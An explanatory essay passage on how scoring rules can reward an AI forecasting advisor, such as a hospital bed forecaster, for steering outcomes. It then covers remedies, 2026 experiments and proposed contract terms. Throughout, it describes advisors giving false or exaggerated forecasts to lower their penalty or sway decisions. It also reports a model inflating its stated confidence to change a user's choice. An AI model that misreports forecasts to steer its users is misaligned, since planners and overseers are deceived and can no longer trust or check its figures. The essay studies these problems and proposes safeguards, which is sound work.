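Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all correct, with average Brier penalties of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09. But a forecast of 100% scores better than any of them, because it raises the chance of a run to 94.6%, for an average penalty of 0.054. The team proved that, under fairly mild assumptions about how outcomes respond to forecasts, a forecast strictly between 0% and 100% is almost never both correct and best-scoring.

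When an advisor forecasts a yes-or-no outcome and is graded by the Brier score, its best-scoring forecast differs from the resulting chance by the sensitivity times the forecast's distance from 50%, unless that forecast is 0% or 100%. If each extra point of forecast raises the chance of overload by 0.2 points, the true chance is 82% when the best-scoring forecast is 90%. If each extra point *lowers* the chance by 0.2 points, the true chance at that same forecast is 98%. An advisor graded this way therefore exaggerates when its forecasts are self-fulfilling and warns too weakly when they are self-defeating.

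A better scoring rule helps only a little. Oesterheld and colleagues constructed rules for yes-or-no events that bring the highest-scoring forecast as close to correct as one likes, but the reward for accuracy then varies enormously with the probability. They compare this to paying an expert millions of dollars for accuracy when the probability is near two-thirds and a few cents when it is near one-half. They also proved that no scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small when there are three or more possible outcomes.

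### Steering through the choice of action

A conditional forecast, which predicts what will happen if people take a given action, removes part of the problem. A correct one exists whenever the forecast affects the outcome only through the action people take. But the advisor can still influence which action they choose.

Boeken and colleagues adapt an example that Othman and Sandholm published in 2010. In hospital terms, suppose plan A prevents overload in 50% of surges and plan B in 25%, and planners choose whichever plan has the higher forecast. If the advisor is honest, they choose A, and its average penalty is 0.25. If it instead forecasts 20% for A and 25% for B, they choose B, and its average penalty falls to about 0.19, but the hospital is overloaded in 75% of surges instead of 50%. The forecast for B is accurate, and nobody discovers that the forecast for A was false because A is never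 tried.

Othman and Sandholm proved that this problem affects every "symmetric" scoring rule, meaning one that doesn't specify which outcomes are good. With a single forecaster and a decision-maker who always takes the action that looks best, no such rule can ensure that this is the action the decision-maker would most prefer.

Adding forecasters doesn't necessarily help. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a market in which experts earn money by improving on the previous forecast. A company is choosing between solar and wind power, and the current forecasts give solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind a two-fifths chance. The last expert agrees about wind but thinks solar has only a one-third chance. If the expert says so, the company chooses wind, and the expert earns nothing because the wind forecast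 was already right. If the expert gives the same solar forecast but falsely claims that wind is hopeless, the company chooses solar, the worse investment, and the expert earns a reward for correcting the solar forecast.

In these examples the false forecast concerns an action that nobody takes. Boeken and colleagues proved that ordinary scoring rules can also reward a false forecast for the action people do take. Suppose the chance of overload is 50% under one plan and 5% under another, and planners choose the first plan when both forecasts are correct. An honest advisor's average penalty is then 0.25. If the advisor instead forecasts 20% for the second plan, and this leads planners to choose it, the average penalty falls to 0.07.

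Real planners are unlikely to choose so perversely. The theorem shows that an ordinary scoring rule can't guarantee an advisor's honesty without some assumption about how decision-makers choose, but an advisor may still be honest without that guarantee.

### Paying for good outcomes

In 2020, Oesterheld and Conitzer showed that a decision-maker can instead reward the advisor with a share of the decision-maker's utility, a number for how good each outcome is. In the example of plans A and B, let utility be 1 if the hospital avoids overload and 0 if it doesn't. An honest advisor then earns 0.50 on average, and one that steers planners to B earns 0.25.

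However, an advisor that puts A at 90% and B at 10% also leads planners to A and earns 0.50. To reward accurate figures as well, Boeken and colleagues add an accuracy bonus that is too small to outweigh the difference in utility between actions. If the bonus is 0.2 times (1 − Brier penalty), the averages are:

| Forecasts for A and B | Plan chosen | Utility | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
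| 50% and 25% (honest) | A | 0.50 | 0.150 | 0.650 |
| 90% and 10% | A | 0.50 | 0.118 | 0.618 |
| 20% and 25% | B | 0.25 | 0.163 | 0.413 |

The decision-maker has to know the smallest difference in utility between any two actions, which is 0.25 here, and keep the bonus below it. They also have to put a number on every outcome. A hospital would need to weigh a postponed hip operation against a patient's night on a trolley, and a ministry would need to weigh deaths against months of lost schooling. Ministers who disagree about those weights can't give the advisor a single utility.

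This reward is also unsafe for a single forecast that people respond to directly, because anyone rewarded for good outcomes would gain by publishing a false figure that had good effects. Boeken and colleagues proved that someone who knows just the causal diagram can rely on the utility score only if the forecast's whole effect comes through the action.

### Random choices, repeated outcomes and rival advisors

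Chen and colleagues proved that a decision-maker who wants a strict incentive for honest forecasts of every action must give every action some chance of selection. Suppose the hospital follows plan A with a probability of 95% and plan B with a probability of 5%, and divides the advisor's penalty by the probability of the plan it followed. An honest advisor's average penalty is

0.95 × (0.25 / 0.95) + 0.05 × (0.1875 / 0.05) = 0.4375

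The probabilities cancel out, so the advisor gains nothing by making either plan more likely.

But the hospital would have to deliberately follow the worse plan in one surge out of 20. Penalties from those surges would count 20 times, so a few unlucky weeks could outweigh the rest of the record. A ministry can't choose at random whether to impose a lockdown. Randomising is more reasonable between options that look about equally good, such as two discharge schedules, and a hospital already running a randomised trial of its options has met the condition.

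Chen and colleagues also found that a decision-maker who maximises expected value can avoid randomising by asking one expert for a recommendation and rewarding the expert according to the result. But with only a recommendation, planners would have no probabilities to check.

Another remedy changes what the score measures. The average Brier penalty has two parts:

(forecast − true chance)² + true chance × (1 − true chance)

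The first part is the forecast's error. The second is the unpredictability of the outcome, which steering can reduce. Boeken and colleagues propose grading only the first part. If *n* cases had the same action and the same forecast *f*, and the outcome occurred in a share *s* of them, an unbiased estimate of the first part is

(*s* − *f*)² − *s*(1 − *s*) / (*n* − 1)

Suppose a hospital has 12 overloads in 20 comparable weeks. If the forecast was 50% each time, the estimate is 0.01 − 0.0126, or about −0.003, which is no sign of error. An unbiased estimate can fall slightly below zero. If the forecast was 95% each time, the estimate is 0.11. In the example with two correct forecasts, the estimate would average zero for both 50% and 95%, so the advisor would gain nothing by causing or avoiding the overload.

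The estimate needs at least two outcomes for each action. For a risk score, thousands of patients can easily provide these. Weekly bed forecasts are harder to grade because some patients stay from one week to the next, so the weeks are not independent. A ministry may face only one epidemic of a given kind, which is too few for the estimate.

In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson proposes using two advisors and scoring each on its own accuracy minus the other's. Steering planners toward a more predictable outcome helps both advisors equally, so it doesn't change either one's score. Suppose planners go by the more favourable of the two forecasts for each plan. If one advisor puts plan A at 20% and the other at its true 50%, planners choose A. The first advisor's average penalty is 0.34 and the second's is 0.25, so the dishonest advisor gets the lower score. The paper also proves that no other kind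 of symmetric score can achieve this.

This remedy would be the easiest for a hospital to adopt, because it requires neither prices for outcomes nor random decisions. But the proof assumes that both advisors know the true probabilities. Two products built on the same language model may make the same errors, which competition between them wouldn't reveal. Advisors also have less incentive to be honest about actions that nobody takes.

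*Joint Scoring Rules* tested forecasting models in a simulated world with eight actions and eight outcomes. Hudson let the models learn to exploit their forecasts' influence on which action was chosen. Models trained for ordinary accuracy became better at forecasting the outcome of the chosen action but worse across all the actions, and the decision-maker's benefit soon levelled off. With the competitive score, accuracy and benefit both kept rising. Competitive training also reduced steering that a model had already learned.

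### Audits and outside interests

In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) considers an expert who faces audits. Suppose the chance of overload would be 80% without a forecast, and each point the forecast is above or below 80% raises or lowers that chance by a quarter of a point. Under the Brier score, the expert does best by forecasting 95%, which raises the true chance to about 84%. If the expert also expects an audit penalty of twice the squared gap between the forecast and 80%, the best forecast falls to 83%. Heavier penalties bring it closer to 80% but never all the way.

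Flat pay with the same audit does lead to 80%, because the expert no longer gains from the outcome. Chan acknowledges that an auditor may find a false forecast as plausible as a true one, and that nobody knows how to penalise an algorithm. A hospital could penalise the company that supplies the algorithm, but the company would then need some way to change the system's behaviour.

An advisor may also have an interest in the decision, as a supplier would if it also provided temporary nurses. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) shows that a decision-maker can restore the incentive for honesty by compensating the expert for decisions that go against the expert's interest. The decision-maker can set the exact compensation only if it knows how large that interest is, which a supplier has reason to hide.

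### What AI systems have done so far

The theory describes an advisor that looks for the forecast with the best expected score. Whether an AI system does this depends partly on its training. Oesterheld and colleagues show that training which treats each outcome as fixed and adjusts only the forecast can lead to correct forecasts without favouring one over another.

*AlphaBet* (2026) uses the Brier score to train language models on questions whose answers are already known. The models' forecasts can't affect those answers, so the training can't reward steering outcomes. *FutureWorld* (2026) trained three open-source models on questions about future events and rewarded the models once the outcomes were known. Their forecasts improved over successive days of training. If people acted on such forecasts, the same training could reward steering.

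Even a system trained only on past events might start to steer outcomes with its forecasts. *Joint Scoring Rules* suggests that a model could learn to search for high-scoring forecasts, and then keep doing so when its forecasts do affect outcomes. Selecting between models could have a similar effect. If a health service tried ten systems and kept the one with the lowest error in live use, it might choose one whose forecasts happened to push outcomes in a predictable direction, although nobody had designed the system to do this.

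Several experiments from 2026 tested parts of this account. None rewarded a model for the accuracy of forecasts that could change their own outcomes, so they are indirect evidence about steering.

**Conflicting interests.** *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) tested eight language models as advisors that knew the true figure but wanted the decision-maker to choose a higher number than was best for the decision-maker. Economic theory predicts that such an advisor will reveal only a broad range. By default, the models instead reported the true figure plus their own bias. For example, an advisor that wanted ten extra beds would say 110 when the hospital needed 100. Planners who knew about the bias could subtract it, but others would open ten beds too many.

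When the researchers told the models how many ranges to use, the strongest model calculated the theoretically correct ranges and used them in 84% to 99% of its messages. Models without step-by-step reasoning never did. In 29 of 32 comparisons, however, the vague strategy would have left the advisor worse off, so the models' openness also benefited the advisor. The experiment doesn't show what the models would do if the advisor gained from being vague.

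**Overstated confidence.** In *The Confidence Game* (2026), a language model had access to its true chance of getting a task right and chose what confidence to report to a user, who then decided whether to delegate the task. On a scale where 1 means always inflating low confidence, the model averaged 0.716 in situations where theory predicts 1. It fell short because it underestimated how willing the user was to delegate and how safe its reputation was. A model that predicts its users more accurately might therefore inflate its confidence more. This is the closest of these results to steering, because the model misreported a probability to change a decision.

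*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) had five leading models forecast the results of experiments that the same models had proposed. It found no evidence that the models were more optimistic about their own proposals. The best model's forecasts, from Opus 5.5, explained about half of the variation in results, and all five models underestimated large changes. An AI system advising a hospital would underestimate the biggest surges if it had the same weakness.

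An advisor can influence decisions only if people act on its advice. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked people to decide on a donation after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person or receiving no advice. People rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisors, but donations did not differ between the three groups. This offers little reassurance for hospitals, where planners have no strong prior preferences about next week's bed count and consult the advisor intending to use its figure.

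Sharadin describes a medical case in which influence could be harder to notice. Researchers have proposed models that predict which treatment an unconscious patient would want. People told that they prefer something become somewhat more likely to prefer it, which would make the model look more accurate. Sharadin argues that hospitals shouldn't test such models on patients until developers can show that training doesn't reward influencing patients' preferences. The danger is limited because the prediction can't influence a patient who is already unconscious. It arises if patients see the predictions earlier, for example while planning their future care.

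### Overstating a forecast for good effect

People may also deliberately overstate a forecast because they expect the exaggeration to do good. Record and Pershing's simulated epidemics had lower peaks when people believed forecasts that were too high. Similarly, the planners who free half a bed for each patient forecast above 100 would free enough beds only if the forecast were 140. If the exaggeration saves lives and does little harm, its defenders can argue that patients matter more than accuracy.

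*Performative paternalism* identifies four wrongs in using a forecast to influence people. The forecaster disguises the attempt as a prediction, takes over a role that belongs to officials, misdescribes the situation, and may impose an outcome that others don't want. All four reduce people's ability to decide for themselves. The paper also reports Winsberg and Harvard's argument that public health measures have costs, so an exaggerated forecast skews officials' comparison of costs and benefits. In their view, influencing people is never a legitimate purpose for a model.

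Exaggeration also reduces trust. Suppose the planners discover that the advisor adds 20 to its forecasts, and start subtracting 20. A forecast of 140 now leads them to free ten beds, no more than an honest 120 would have before. If the advisor then gives an honest forecast of 120, they read it as 100 and free none, which leaves the hospital 20 beds short.

Exaggerating a forecast also makes it harder to hold anyone accountable. If the forecast was 140 and the need turns out to be 100, nobody can tell from the record whether the model was wrong, the planners' response worked, or somebody added 20 on purpose. With an AI advisor, the exaggeration might come from a training reward that no official approved.

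*Performative paternalism* nevertheless defends some attempts to influence people. A doctor who warns a patient does so openly and with the patient's consent, and a central bank may have a mandate to influence inflation expectations. The paper also defends some influence that isn't open. Its example is a model of climate negotiations in which every country does best by continuing to pollute, whatever the others do. If governments believe the model, they may keep polluting and make it come true. Scientists who realise this can keep using the model, say nothing, or switch to a more hopeful one. Each choice affects the outcome without the public's consent. Because the scientists must choose one, the paper concludes that at least one must be justifiable.

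That argument doesn't apply to a false bed forecast. In the climate example, the evidence doesn't settle which model is right, so scientists can choose the hopeful one without saying anything they believe is false. An advisor that estimates 120 and reports 140 is misreporting its estimate. The argument also depends on scientists being unable to disclose the model's influence, because a summary for policymakers may have no room for it. A forecast for a handful of hospital planners can include that disclosure.

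The philosopher Khosrowi proposes that modellers should make the same choices whatever outcome they hope for. *Performative paternalism* objects that this would require them to ignore effects they can foresee. An advisor can satisfy both the proposal and the objection by reporting the forecast without adjusting it and describing its likely effect alongside.

In the hospital example, the advisor can achieve the benefit without exaggerating. The planners' mistake is to free too few beds, and the advisor can correct it by forecasting 120 and recommending that they free 20. If a shortage does more harm than a few empty beds, the hospital can openly plan for 130 and explain why.

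### Working terms for an AI advisor

A hospital or ministry could write the following terms into its agreement with whoever supplies or runs the system.

1. **The advisor gives a forecast for each action.** For example, the hospital will need 120 beds if all surgery goes ahead, 100 if it postpones 20 operations, and 95 if it postpones 25. Mathematical proof supports this term where the forecast affects the outcome only through the action. Whether that is true of a particular hospital is a matter of judgement.
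2. **Each forecast states what it assumes about people's response.** The figure of 100 beds might assume that none of the postponed patients comes in as an emergency. This term rests mainly on argument, because without a stated assumption nobody can later tell a faulty model from a wrong guess about behaviour. The assumption should appear right next to the figure, since many people in Britain mistook the pandemic committee's scenarios for predictions.
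3. **The forecast is separate from the recommendation.** The advisor should also state the rule that connects them, such as "postpone surgery if the chance of overload exceeds 20%". Some experimental evidence supports this. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) found that models' decisions don't always match their stated probabilities and the decision rule in their instructions. In weaker models, the mismatch also depended on the wording of the question, an effect that largely disappeared in the strongest ones. If planners can see the probability, the rule and the recommendation, they can spot a mismatch themselves.
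4. **The hospital logs who saw each forecast, when they saw it and what they did.** This rests on argument. Analysts can't trace a forecast's effects without such a record, which Scotland lacks for its emergency admission score. A log alone wouldn't reveal what would have happened without the forecast, but it would show where to look.
5. **A named person makes the decision.** This also rests on argument. A person can explain a choice between patients' competing interests and answer for it, while a penalty means nothing to an algorithm. The term achieves little if that person approves every recommendation without reading it, so the log should record how often they depart from the advice and why.

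The agreement should also say how the hospital will grade the advisor. Low error in live use shouldn't be the only basis for payment, renewal or retraining, because steering outcomes toward the forecasts can lower that error. A safer test uses outcomes that the forecasts couldn't have affected, such as those of patients whose doctors didn't see the forecasts. Where no such outcomes exist, the hospital can run a second, independently built advisor and grade each on how much it beats the other. The two-advisor arrangement is supported by proofs and a simulation, so a hospital that adopts it should treat the first year as a trial.
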